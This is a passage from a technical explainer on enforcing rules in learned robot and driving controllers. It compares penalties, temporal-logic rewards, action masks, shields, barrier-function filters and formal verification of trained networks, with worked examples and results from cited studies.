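where α lies between −1 and 1 and Δ is zero or more. With α at 1 this is the familiar subtracted penalty, and with α at 0 it replaces the task reward with a fixed loss.

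The researchers tested their method on Aurora, which is not a robot but a learned controller that decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. A controller that keeps raising its rate can crowd out other senders on the same link, so the researchers wrote a program against three increases in a row. They set α to 0 and, after some experiments, chose a loss of 4.5 for each blocked action. (The paper prints Δ as −4.5, which would turn the penalty into a bonus under its own formula.) Losses below 2 were too small to change the behaviour, and losses of 10 or more disrupted the main task.

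The ordinary controller broke the limit of two increases in a row 35 to 45 times per 400-step episode, or in 9 to 11 per cent of steps. With the penalty, the rate fell to 0.34 per cent, or one or two violations per episode, and the controller earned a similar reward. But it needed about 40,000 rounds of training, compared with 3,000 for the ordinary one. Part of the delay may have occurred because the controller's observation, which was left unchanged, did not include whether an increase was currently blocked.

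Even this short program seems to contain an error. As printed, its counter starts to block increases only after the third in a row, one step later than the text describes. Such errors are easier to find in a short program, but somebody still has to check for them. Corsi and colleagues later used scenario-based programs for the Turtlebot's rules.

### Rewards from temporal logic

*Temporal logic* is a formal language for rules about time, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In *signal temporal logic*, the basic statements are inequalities about measured quantities, and the operators can carry time limits, as in "always return to the lane within two seconds". Software can translate such a formula into an automaton. It can also calculate a drive's *robustness*, the margin by which the drive satisfies or violates the formula. For the rule "always stay below 25 metres per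 second", speeds of 20, 27 and 22 give margins of 5, −2 and 3, and the drive's robustness is the smallest of these, −2.

Robustness is hard to use directly as a reward because it depends on the whole drive. Once the car has reached 27 metres per second, careful driving can no longer raise the minimum. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, solve this with an automaton that also contains clocks. In their worked example, a robot has to reach the region between 3 and 5 and return within one unit of time whenever it leaves. Each departure starts a new clock. The clocks carry weights because sensors are noisy, so a position close to the boundary counts as partly inside and partly outside. After readings of 3.1 and 5.0, two clocks are running. At the next reading the robot is well inside the region, but the first clock stands at 1.2, which is past the limit.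 The automaton therefore marks a tenth of the total weight as failed, permanently lowering the maximum reward per step from 0.1 to 0.09.

The policy receives the list of clocks and weights and its usual observation. Each fully satisfied step gives a reward of *r* and multiplies later rewards by 1 − *r*, so the rewards from an unbroken series of such steps add up to exactly 1. Bozkurt and colleagues show that a policy with an average return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. Like the guarantee for the threshold penalty, this one applies to a perfect policy, and training may only come close to one. The list of clocks has a fixed length, and any departure that doesn't fit counts as a failure. In simulated control tasks, their policies learned faster and satisfied long rules more often than policies that received past observations and a robustness reward.

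*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses formulas only for short events and assigns rewards with a hand-designed automaton. For a car in highway-env, one event is having another car directly ahead and too close for ten steps, and another is staying out of the right-hand lane for ten steps. A larger penalty for the second event made the car return to the right-hand lane more reliably.

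They also used a formula to stop a policy from getting stuck at a low reward. A cart balancing a pole had to visit region A and then move to region B. Each step earned a reward of 2 after the visit to A and 10 in B, and in some training runs the cart never left the first region. They added a rule that ended the attempt if the cart stayed on the wrong side for 300 steps. All ten runs with the rule reached a total reward of about 3,000, while some of the ten without it levelled off at around 800.

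The designer still has to state the rule. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that methods of this kind need a formula or an automaton before they can start.

### Traffic law as a reward

Traffic law is an obvious source of rules, but few learned driving policies use it. Most reinforcement learning systems in CARLA optimize for task success without explicitly checking for rule violations, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*.

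Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, wrote three German motorway rules in signal temporal logic: keep a safe distance, do not drive faster than traffic on the left, and stay in the right-hand lane where a sign forbids overtaking. A conventional planner chose the car's path two seconds ahead, which can be too short because a car halfway past a long lorry may be unable to return to the right before the sign. The researchers therefore trained a network to predict future robustness and let the planner use its predictions. A direct check of the rule began to mark positions as bad 50 metres before the sign. The network's predictions began to fall at about 70 metres, and earlier in the left lane than in the right. Quint and colleagues wanted this kind of early warning from their danger score. However, the paper's evidence is maps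 of predicted values, and it does not report how many violations the predictions prevented.

*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) used parts of the UK Highway Code on speed, following distance and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists. The driving model first learned to imitate a scripted driver in CARLA. In the second stage, it proposed four actions for each camera image. A separate vision model described the scene, a logic program determined which rules applied, and a simple model of the car predicted the effect of each action. Each action scored +1 for every applicable rule it obeyed and −1 for every one it broke. The reward was the average of these scores, plus a bonus of up to 0.05, minus the squared difference from the scripted driver's action.

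Averaging weakens each rule when several apply. Obeying a rule instead of breaking it raises the reward by 2.05 if no other rule applies, but only by about 0.68 if all three do. Releasing an accelerator that the scripted driver had fully pressed lowers the reward by 1, so when all three rules apply, the model could get a higher reward by copying the driver and breaking the rule.

In the best version, the share of rule checks passed rose from 92.9 to 97.6 per cent on about 3,600 test images. Despite its high starting score, the imitation model had never slowed down when it had to give way. After the second stage, it did so every time. On icy roads, compliance with the speed rule rose from 43.6 to 100 per cent. The scripted driver had sometimes broken that rule, and the model had copied it. Compliance with the following-distance rule rose by only two to four percentage points, probably because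 following distance depends on what other cars do over a longer period.

The same checks supplied both the reward and the test score, so a mistake in the description of a scene would not show up in the results. Each check also covers only a short stretch after a single action. A car passes the giving-way check as soon as it begins to slow down, and the model never drove on from that point in the test, so the results don't show whether the car would have stopped.

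A formula in the reward acts on the policy only through training, like any other penalty. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) notes that earlier work on rewards from signal temporal logic did not enforce the formula while the robot was learning, and proposes a method that does. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues penalise their highway car for following too closely, but they think it should be strictly prohibited from accelerating when another car is already too near, and they plan to block that action instead.

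## Removing the forbidden action from the policy's choices

A penalty discourages the forbidden action but leaves it available. A designer can instead set up the robot's outputs, or the software that processes them, so that the action never reaches the motors. For the two-pedal rule, this takes a few lines of code and works from the first step of training. Rules about situations are much harder to enforce this way because the software has to predict what situation each action will lead to.

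### Outputs that cannot express a violation

The simplest option is to give the policy a single output, *a*, which runs from −1 for full brake to 1 for full accelerator. The program then calculates the pedal commands:

$$u = \max(a, 0), \qquad v = \max(-a, 0)$$

At least one of *u* and *v* is always zero, so *uv* = 0 whatever the network's weights. Exploration noise cannot break the rule either, because noise on *a* only changes how hard the car accelerates or brakes. With separate outputs, noise around a mean brake command of zero broke the rule in almost a third of training steps.

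Bári and Palkovics (2025) trained a racing agent with such an output in *Vision based driving agent for race car simulation environments*. The agent drove in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator, and used camera images to choose a steering angle and a value of *a* 20 times a second. It could complete a lap after about 10 million training steps, and it matched a professional driver's lap times after about a billion. Racing experts could not tell its throttle and brake signal from a human's. It also learned to ease off the brake when the wheels were about to lock, although it received no wheel speed data.

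A single output therefore doesn't prevent very fast driving, at least in that car and simulator. But Bári and Palkovics had no agent with separate pedals for comparison, so their results don't show whether merging the pedals made the car slower. Even if pressing both pedals at once would make a car corner faster, a policy with a single output can't do that.

A policy that chooses from a list of actions can obey the rule in the same way, if no action on the list presses both pedals. Bienhoff's agent in CARLA had seven throttle and brake pairs: throttle at 1, 0.5 or 0.25 with the brake released, brake at 1, 0.5 or 0.25 with the throttle released, and coasting. Choosing a level for each pedal independently would have allowed 16 pairs, nine of which press both. The drawback of the list is coarse control, since this agent could not brake at 10 per cent.

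Bienhoff built the pedal rule into the list of actions but enforced the steering rules with penalties. A fixed list would not have worked for steering, because whether a right turn is wrong depends on the navigation command, so the set of permitted actions has to change from step to step.

### Masks

A mask makes that change. Let φ(s,a) be 1 if action *a* is permitted in situation *s* and 0 if it is not. The mask multiplies the network's probabilities π by φ and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

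$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \varphi(s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}$$

One sequence rule forbids accelerating for two steps after braking. One step after the car brakes, the network might give accelerating a probability of 0.5, coasting 0.3 and braking 0.2. The mask sets the first to zero and divides the others by their sum, 0.5, so the car coasts with probability 0.6 and brakes with probability 0.4. The program uses the automaton that tracks the rule to determine when to apply the mask.

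Masks are harder to build for continuous commands. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 47 papers on methods with hard safety guarantees and found masks only for policies that choose from a list of actions. They proposed a continuous version that scales the full range of outputs down to the permitted range. If steering normally runs from −1 to 1 and only −0.3 to 0.3 is safe, the program multiplies every output by 0.3.

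Their version requires the permitted commands to form a box with the same centre as the full range. The two-pedal rule doesn't meet this requirement, because the centre of the square of pedal commands is (0.5, 0.5), which presses both pedals. The single output *a* solves the problem by mapping its range onto the two permitted edges.

### One projection by hand

If the network already has two separate pedal outputs, a shield can correct the commands afterwards. *Projection* replaces a forbidden command with the nearest permitted one. Suppose the network outputs *u* = 0.6 for the accelerator and *v* = 0.4 for the brake. Releasing the brake gives (0.6, 0), at a distance of 0.4 from the original command, while releasing the accelerator gives (0, 0.4), at a distance of 0.6. Projection therefore picks (0.6, 0).

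That is a bad choice because the distance between two pedal commands doesn't measure how differently the car will move or how dangerous the change is. In the simulated car whose acceleration is 4*u* − 8*v*, the proposed command would have slowed the car at 0.8 metres per second squared, but the projected command speeds it up at 2.4.

The designer can choose another correction. One is to release the accelerator whenever the policy brakes. Another is to find the single-pedal command that gives the same motion as the proposed one. The resulting accelerations, in metres per second squared, differ a great deal:

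| Proposed command | Motion proposed | Nearest command | Brake takes priority | Same motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u* = 0.6, *v* = 0.4 | −0.8 | (0.6, 0): +2.4 | (0, 0.4): −3.2 | (0, 0.1): −0.8 |
| *u* = 1, *v* = 0.3 | +1.6 | (1, 0): +4.0 | (0, 0.3): −2.4 | (0.4, 0): +1.6 |

Projection to the nearest command also makes the car jerk. It changes a proposal of (0.50, 0.49) to (0.50, 0), which accelerates the car at 2, but changes (0.49, 0.50) to (0, 0.50), which slows it at 4. Changing each network output by 0.01 therefore changes the car's acceleration by 6. Giving the brake priority moves the jump to the point where the brake command passes the tolerance, so a noisy brake output could repeatedly cut the accelerator. Choosing an allowed command that produces the same motion as the proposal avoids jumps, but the designer has to know how the car responds to each pedal.

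### The brake-throttle override

A *brake-throttle override* cuts the engine's response to the accelerator when the driver presses both pedals. It is a shield for human drivers, and carmakers made it standard in the United States without a law requiring it.

The US standard for accelerator controls requires the engine to return to idle when the driver releases the pedal. NHTSA proposed an update in 2002 but withdrew it in 2004 because the test procedures needed more work. On 28 August 2009, four people died near San Diego in a Lexus travelling at very high speed. Investigators found evidence that floor mats had trapped the accelerator. The car had no override, and the driver, who had served in the California Highway Patrol for 19 years, could not control it even though he braked long enough for the heat to destroy some of the brake parts.

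In April 2012, NHTSA proposed requiring a brake-throttle override in light vehicles with electronic throttles. Each vehicle would have had to stop within a set distance with the accelerator pressed. The agency quoted NASA, which had studied unintended acceleration in Toyotas and described an override as "a broad defense against unintended engine power", whether the cause was electronic, mechanical or in the software. A shield for a learned policy has the same advantage, because it works regardless of why the brake and throttle commands are both above zero.

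Drivers and companies replied that pressing both pedals is sometimes intentional and desirable. Many individuals wanted an exemption for manual cars, where an override could interfere with heel-and-toe shifting, which uses the brake and accelerator together during a gear change. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in May 2019. The agency saw no need for a requirement because manufacturers had by then voluntarily fitted an override to every 2018 model-year light vehicle on sale in the country.

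NHTSA pointed out that the override works only if the driver presses the brake, so it does nothing for a driver who hits the accelerator by mistake. A filter for the two-pedal rule has the same gap, because it would allow a policy to accelerate into a wall as long as the brake was released.

NHTSA has proposed dropping the requirement for hand- or foot-operated brake controls in vehicles that only an automated system can drive, according to Truck Parts and Service's *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement* (2026). Such a car may have no brake pedal, so any override would have to compare the software's commands instead of the positions of two pedals.

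### What a shield needs for rules about situations

A shield only has to compare two numbers to enforce the two-pedal rule, but it has to look ahead to prevent a collision. The car in the earlier example approaches a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. If it spends another tenth of a second at full accelerator, it covers about 2 metres and reaches 20.4 metres per second, from which it needs 26 metres to stop. The shield therefore has to block the accelerator before anything dangerous has happened, when the wall is less than about 28 metres away.

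This calculation depends on a model of how the car moves. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 54 metres to stop. A shield that still uses 8 will then permit a command that makes the crash unavoidable.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) showed how to generate such a shield automatically. The designer supplies the rule in temporal logic and a rough model of the environment with a finite number of states. The model must include everything that might happen next, but it doesn't need probabilities. A program then treats the problem as a game in which the environment picks the worst of these possibilities and the robot responds. It computes the *winning region*, the set of states from which the robot can obey the rule forever in any environment that fits the model. The shield permits an action only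 if every possible result lies in the winning region.

One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank. The learning agent opens and closes an inlet valve and tries to save energy, but the tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each setting for at least three seconds. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. Opening the valve may therefore add 6 litres before the agent can close it again, so the shield blocks the agent from opening it when the level is above 93 litres. The combined game has 602 states, and the program built the shield in less than a second.

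This kind of shield can work only if the rule is *realizable*, meaning that the robot has some way of obeying it whatever the environment does. Krasowski and colleagues require each permitted action to lead only to safe situations that offer at least one further permitted action. A robot that starts in such a situation never runs out of safe choices. The guarantee doesn't cover a robot that starts in any other situation, such as a car that someone switches to automatic mode 15 metres from the wall.

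The two-pedal rule is always realizable because the car can release a pedal, but "never collide" is not realizable in traffic because another driver can hit a parked car. Designers therefore often use a weaker rule that ignores collisions the robot could not have prevented and did not cause.

Rules that are realizable separately can also conflict. Suppose one rule requires at least 20 per cent accelerator on a motorway slip road, and another requires braking when the car ahead is closer than 10 metres. If both apply at once, the car can satisfy them only by pressing both pedals, which the two-pedal rule forbids, so no shield can enforce all three. With penalties, the policy would break the rule with the smallest penalty, and people might not notice the conflict. Trying to build a shield from the three rules would reveal the conflict before the car drives.

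### Shields that use probabilities

A rule can also depend on something the robot is unsure about, such as whether a shape in a camera image is a pedestrian. A *probabilistic logic shield* replaces the yes-or-no test φ in the mask with the probability that an action is safe. It calculates that probability from logical rules and uncertain sensor readings.

Suppose the policy would accelerate with probability 0.7 and brake with probability 0.3, and the shield estimates that accelerating is safe with probability 0.2 and braking with probability 0.99. Multiplying gives 0.14 and 0.297, which rescale to 0.32 and 0.68 so that they sum to 1. The car is now more likely to brake, but it still accelerates about a third of the time. The shield makes safer actions more likely, but it forbids an action only when it estimates the probability that the action is safe as 0. For the two-pedal rule, this estimate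 is always 0 or 1, so the shield would behave exactly like an ordinary mask.

Training can take the shield into account because the adjusted probabilities change smoothly with the network's weights. However, the result depends on how accurate the estimates are. Krasowski and colleagues point out that methods that rely on probabilities sometimes fail to recognise an unsafe action.

### Shields for continuous motion

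Alshiekh and colleagues' method needs a small number of states, but a robot's position and speed vary continuously. Krasowski and colleagues describe several ways to calculate safe regions for continuous systems. One of the most general, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, becomes impractical with more than about four variables, and a humanoid has dozens of joint angles and speeds.

Many designers therefore use a *control barrier function*, which measures how far the robot is from danger. Let *h* be the distance in metres between the robot and the nearest obstacle. The filter requires that *h* never shrink faster than α*h* per second, where α is a constant chosen by the designer. The robot may approach quickly from far away but has to slow down as it gets closer.

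With α = 1 and an obstacle half a metre away, the robot may approach the obstacle at up to 0.5 metres per second. If the policy proposes 1.2 metres per second towards the obstacle and 0.3 sideways, the filter reduces the approach speed to 0.5 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. This is also a projection, because the result is the permitted velocity closest to the proposed one. Projection works better here than it did for the pedals because the permitted velocities form a region without gaps.

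The filter assumes that the robot can change its velocity instantly, which no real robot can do. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of filter on a simulated object that moves along a line and can accelerate or brake at no more than 1 unit. The object had to stay within 1 unit of the centre, but its reward drew it outwards. It stayed inside in 99.95 per cent of the attempts in which that was possible when α was 0.5, but left the safe zone every time when α was 3.

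The difference comes from how much braking is required. An object approaching the edge at the speed limit α*h* has to brake at α²*h* to stay within that limit. With α = 3, the required braking exceeds what is available whenever the edge is more than a ninth of a unit away. With α = 0.5, the required braking never exceeds half a unit. A filter with a formal guarantee can therefore fail completely on a machine that doesn't match the filter's model.

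### How shields affect learning

Alshiekh and colleagues trained agents with and without shields on several small tasks. In one, a simulated car had to drive around a block without hitting the walls. With a shield, the car never crashed and learned faster, while the car without one was still crashing at the end of training. Agents with and without a shield both learned the best policy for the water tank, but those with a shield learned it much sooner. A shield speeds up learning because the agent doesn't spend time on actions that end in failure.

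Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, projection and *action replacement*, which substitutes a safe action that need not resemble the proposed one. In their main task, a simulated drone had to hover in gusts of wind. They tested five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. All three methods prevented every violation, as the theory predicts. The agents without protection still broke the safety limits after training converged.

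Replacement earned the highest reward on average, even though it picked a safe action at random. It also intervened less often than projection. Projection moves an action only to the edge of what is safe, which can leave the drone with very few safe actions in the next step. Rounding errors also sometimes left the projection without a solution, so the program needed a fallback. Krasowski and colleagues don't recommend projection unless the designer already has a suitable barrier function or planner. They tested only the drone and a pendulum, so the ranking may differ for other robots.

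When a shield corrects an action, the learning algorithm can record either the proposed action or the executed one. Suppose the network proposes (0.6, 0.4) and the shield executes (0, 0.4). If the program records the executed action, PPO will treat it as a choice of the current policy, although the policy might rarely choose it. In the drone experiments, recording the executed action made training with replacement worse. The best results came from recording the proposed action and subtracting a constant penalty from the reward whenever the shield intervened. Agents trained this way even received more reward than the unprotected ones.

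Penalizing rejected actions doesn't always help. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' tasks, a robot had to visit several places in a grid while avoiding a moving obstacle. The only agent that found the best route gave the shield three ranked actions and received no penalty when the shield rejected one. Agents that were penalized for rejected actions settled on worse routes. While the shield is running, a rejected action does no harm, so penalizing it can make the agent needlessly cautious.

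### Taking the filter away

The penalty for interventions matters much more if the filter will be removed later. A policy that receives the full reward for a corrected action has no reason to stop proposing the original one, so it may press both pedals as soon as someone switches the shield off. Huang and Ontañón's game agents similarly chose many invalid squares once they lost their mask. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the shield has to stay on after training, even if the agent was penalized, because penalties do not guarantee that it stops choosing unsafe actions.

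Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, nevertheless set out to train policies that could do without one. Their program applies a barrier filter to every action during training. It also subtracts an amount that grows with the size of the correction, so the policy learns to propose actions that need none. They tested the two parts separately on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting walls or obstacles. The success rates in 1,000 new layouts were:

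| Method of training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than a policy trained without one. The filter had kept it from encountering the consequences of the actions it proposed. Adding the penalty during training prevented this collapse, but the policy still failed in 7.3 per cent of layouts without the filter, compared with 1 per cent with it.

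Most of the benefit seems to come from the penalty. With the filter off, the policy trained with both the penalty and the filter did only 0.8 percentage points better than the one trained with the penalty alone, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap widened to about four points when the researchers trained the policies with random disturbances. The filter helped more clearly during training, when it prevented violations and sped up learning.

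Yang and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and ran it without a filter. They left the filter out because, on a real robot, it relies on noisy estimates of the robot's position and speed, and may correct safe actions or miss unsafe ones. The robot steered around obstacles even when an operator's command would have taken it into one, and it climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, where an ordinarily trained policy stumbled. But these were demonstrations, with no count of failures over many attempts, and the success rates from the simpler simulation suggest that some failures would remain.

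Without the filter, the policy tends to follow the rule but is no longer guaranteed to. For a humanoid with poor state estimates, that guarantee may not have been reliable anyway. The filter for the two-pedal rule needs no estimates and almost no computing time, so there is little reason to remove it. If a single signed output controls both pedals, no separate filter is needed.

### When a hard ban does harm

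A strict filter can prevent a robot from doing its task. If the filter permits only actions that are provably safe even when everyone else behaves in the worst possible way, a car may never find a gap in traffic that it is allowed to enter. Krasowski and colleagues give the example of a car that stays at the side of the road forever.

A ban can also be dangerous when the robot has only bad options. If a car can avoid a child only by crossing a solid line, a mask that removes every line-crossing action forces it to hit the child. A small enough penalty for crossing the line would let it swerve. A designer who prefers a mask can rank the rules and lift the less important ones when no action satisfies them all.

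The two-pedal rule rarely causes this kind of conflict, because releasing the accelerator never weakens braking. However, it does forbid some useful manoeuvres. On a steep hill, for instance, a driver can hold the car on the brake while pressing the accelerator until the engine begins to pull. A car that obeys the rule may roll back for a moment unless it has a separate hill-hold function.

When no safe action exists, projection has no answer, because there is no permitted action to move to. *FAITH* addresses this with a filter that is itself a neural network. A second network estimates *Q*(*s*,*a*), the worst harm that will follow if the robot takes action *a* in situation *s* and then behaves as safely as it can. A value of zero or less means that the robot can still stay out of trouble. The filter learns to replace a proposed action *a* with the action *a*′ that minimises

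$$\lVert a' - a \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\bigl[Q(s,a') + \delta\bigr]_+$$

where δ is a safety margin, λ is a large weight, and the brackets with a plus sign turn negative values into zero. If a safe action exists, the second term can fall to zero, so the filter makes roughly the smallest correction that achieves this. If none exists, the second term dominates and the filter picks the action with the least expected harm. The policy that proposes the actions trains through the filter and receives only the task reward.

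Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated humanoid that had to walk without any part of its body entering a protected area representing a person. Over 4,096 attempts, the filter raised the share of attempts without a violation from 80.37 to 99.95 per cent and kept 97 per cent of the reward. The best-matched barrier filter earned about the same reward but avoided violations in 99.71 per cent of attempts, leaving roughly twelve attempts with violations instead of two.

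In a harder test, a push could knock the robot towards the protected area. When the push was too strong to resist, the robot let itself fall away from the area. It avoided a violation in 85.45 per cent of attempts, barely more than the best barrier filter's 84.52 per cent, and earned less reward because it fell more readily. A rule against falling would have prevented the manoeuvre that protected the person.

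This flexibility means giving up a formal guarantee, because both the estimate of harm and the filter are learned approximations. Training the filter also still requires choosing a penalty weight, λ, that is large enough. A filter trained with half the usual maximum weight kept the object on a line safe in 99.99 per cent of attempts where safety was possible, while one trained with a quarter of that maximum did so in only 0.01 per cent.

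## Checking the trained network against the rule

A filter controls what reaches the pedals, but it doesn't show what the network outputs. To find out, a designer can freeze the weights after training and analyse the network. A frozen network is a long formula, so a program can check all of its inputs at once instead of trying them one by one.

### A search for one bad input

For the two-pedal rule with a tolerance of 0.02, the verification program searches for an input that makes *u* and *v* both exceed 0.02. If the search finishes, it produces either such an input or a proof that none exists.

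Take a tiny network with one input, *d*, which is the desired speed minus the current speed, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. It has two neurons of a common type that replaces negative values with zero:

$$u = \max(0, d), \qquad v = \max(0, -d)$$

*u* exceeds 0.02 only if *d* is above 0.02, and *v* exceeds 0.02 only if *d* is below −0.02. No number satisfies both conditions, so no violation exists.

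Now suppose training had produced a slightly different second neuron, *v* = max(0, 0.2 − *d*). At *d* = 0.1, both commands are 0.1, so the car presses both pedals. It does so whenever *d* is between 0.02 and 0.18, that is, when the car is slightly too slow.

One way to automate this reasoning is to split each neuron into two cases, one where its output is zero and one where it isn't. Within each combination of cases the network is linear, so a program can quickly check whether a violation is possible. Two neurons give four combinations, but the 64 hidden neurons of the Turtlebot's network give up to 2^64, or about 18 billion billion. A program can usually rule out most of them in large groups, but in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the network's size, as Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) explain in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*.

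Another way is to calculate bounds on the outputs for a whole range of inputs. If the bounds rule out a violation, the range is safe. If they don't, the program splits the range and tries again. For the faulty network, the search could go like this:

| Range of *d* | *u* | *v* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0.2 or more | safe |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.2 | undecided, split |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 | safe |
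| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.2 | undecided, split |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0 | safe |
| 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.2 | undecided, try the midpoint |

At the midpoint, 0.125, the network outputs *u* = 0.125 and *v* = 0.075, which is a counterexample.

Random testing would also find this fault quickly, because it affects 8 per cent of the range. But if the 0.2 were 0.042, the network would break the rule only for *d* between 0.02 and 0.022, a thousandth of the range. A thousand random tests would then have a 37 per cent chance of missing the fault, while splitting the neurons into cases would still find it at once.

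The proof for the first network holds for every *d*, regardless of its source. A policy with a billion weights could calculate *d* from camera images and would still satisfy the two-pedal rule as long as these two neurons were its final layer. This design is the same as the single signed output, and it needs no verifier. Verification matters when the network calculates the two pedals separately, or when the rule also depends on sensor measurements.

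### Training the Turtlebot to follow three rules

Corsi and colleagues used both penalties and verification on their Turtlebot. They had noticed three bad habits in robots trained on the task reward alone, and they wrote a rule against each:

- The robot must not turn left straight after turning right, or the reverse.
- It must not turn more than 180 degrees in one direction, because a shorter turn the other way would do.
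- It must not turn at all when the target is straight ahead and the path is clear.

Each rule was a small scenario-based program that blocked the forbidden action. During training, each blocked action the robot chose added 1 to that rule's violation count, and a separate multiplier for each rule turned the count into a penalty.

Ordinary multipliers reduced the violations, but the robot no longer reached its target reliably. Corsi and colleagues therefore rescaled the multipliers and the weight of the task reward so that they added up to 1, as Roy and colleagues had done, and capped the multipliers' share at one half. The multipliers stayed at zero until the robot had succeeded in more than 60 per cent of its last 100 attempts, so it learned to navigate first and to follow the rules later. Their learning rate was a tenth of the policy's.

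The cap limits the penalty for a violation to 1, which equals the task reward for reaching the target. A penalty of 1 is probably enough to discourage a pointless turn, but the method does not ensure that it exceeds the threshold penalty in every situation.

The researchers trained each kind of policy with more than 100 random seeds. Some policies trained on the task reward alone reached the target in about 95 per cent of attempts, but their average levelled off at about 87 per cent. Policies trained with the rules averaged about 95 per cent. The policies without rules broke the three rules about 13, 3 and 17 times per attempt, while those with rules almost never broke them. The rules probably improved navigation because they forbid wasted movement. A rule against something useful, such as a racing driver's use of both pedals in a corner, would be unlikely to improve performance.

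Corsi and colleagues also compared their method with the fixed penalties that Yerushalmi and colleagues used. They compared success rates at a penalty of 1 per violation and back-and-forth turns at a penalty of 0.05, and they report fewer violations with their method. They add that a designer may have to retune fixed penalties for every new rule. But each penalty appears in only one of the two comparisons, so a fixed penalty between the two might have worked just as well.

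### Which networks comply

The researchers then selected 60 networks of each kind, all with a success rate of at least 85 per cent. They checked every network against every rule with a verifier called Marabou, which had up to 36 hours for each check:

| Rule | Training | Violation found | Proved compliant | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No back-and-forth turns | Without rules | 60 | 0 | 0 |
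| No back-and-forth turns | With rules | 22 | 38 | 0 |
| No turns above 180° | Without rules | 51 | 0 | 9 |
| No turns above 180° | With rules | 0 | 41 | 19 |
| No turning when clear | Without rules | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| No turning when clear | With rules | 9 | 34 | 17 |

For each rule, Marabou proved compliance in between 57 and 68 per cent of the networks trained with the rules and in none of those trained without them. The table reports each rule separately, so the number of networks proved compliant with all three rules could be anywhere from 0 to 34.

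A very low violation rate in the simulator was weak evidence that a network followed the rules. Robots trained with the rules had almost stopped turning back and forth there, yet 22 of the 60 networks still do it for some input. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022) argues that such an input could occur in a real room, because a robot without a map can meet any arrangement of obstacles and therefore any combination of sensor readings.

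The better networks also took longer to check. Marabou ran out of time on 36 of the 180 checks of networks trained with the rules, but on only 9 of the 180 checks of the others. Proving that a network obeys a rule requires covering all inputs, while a single input is enough to show a violation. A timeout leaves it unknown whether the network obeys the rule, so a cautious designer would discard the network.

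The penalties raised the share of compliant networks, and the proofs showed which ones complied. If 38 of 60 networks comply, a designer needs to train and check fewer than two on average to find a compliant one.

The share of policies that pass can be much lower. Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, trained 5,000 policies to steer a simulated endoscope through a colon. They shrank each camera image to 16 brightness values, partly to make verification feasible. They then checked the 300 policies that reached the end most often against four rules. Each rule forbids steering towards an edge of the image that is bright because the wall is close. Only three of the 300 policies obeyed all four rules for every input. The cost function used in training counted contact with the wall but did not count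 steering towards bright edges, which may help to explain the low share.

### Larger networks

The Turtlebot's network has about 1,500 weights. Verifiers have improved since 2022, and researchers compare them every year in the VNN-COMP competition. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). In 2026, 13 tools took part.

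Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that, in one set of tests, three tools completed all 186 checks of ACAS Xu, a group of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and about 13,000 weights. The time limit was about two minutes per check, although some of these checks had originally taken days or never finished. Current tools might therefore complete many of the Turtlebot checks that timed out.

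The range of inputs can matter more than the number of weights in determining whether a tool can complete a check. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, completed all 18 checks of an image classifier with 138 million weights, but each check tested only whether changing the pixels of one picture could change the classifier's answer. A rule about pedals has to hold for every picture the camera might take. α,β-CROWN completed 38 of 60 checks of other image classifiers, though 36 of the 60 were chosen because the tool had taken more than 100 seconds on them or failed to complete them.

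Verifiers are still far from being able to check large robot policies that combine images and language. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* avoids this problem by dividing the policy in two. A large model interprets the images and instructions and outputs a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. A network with two layers of 32 neurons then chooses the action from these numbers and readings from safety sensors such as a lidar. The verifier checks only the small network and requires the rule to hold whatever numbers the large model outputs. A shield handles the parts of the input range where the verifier cannot confirm the rule. The guarantee is statistical, because the verifier shows only that violations very probably occupy at most a small fraction of the range it marks as safe.

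### Rules that depend on what happens next

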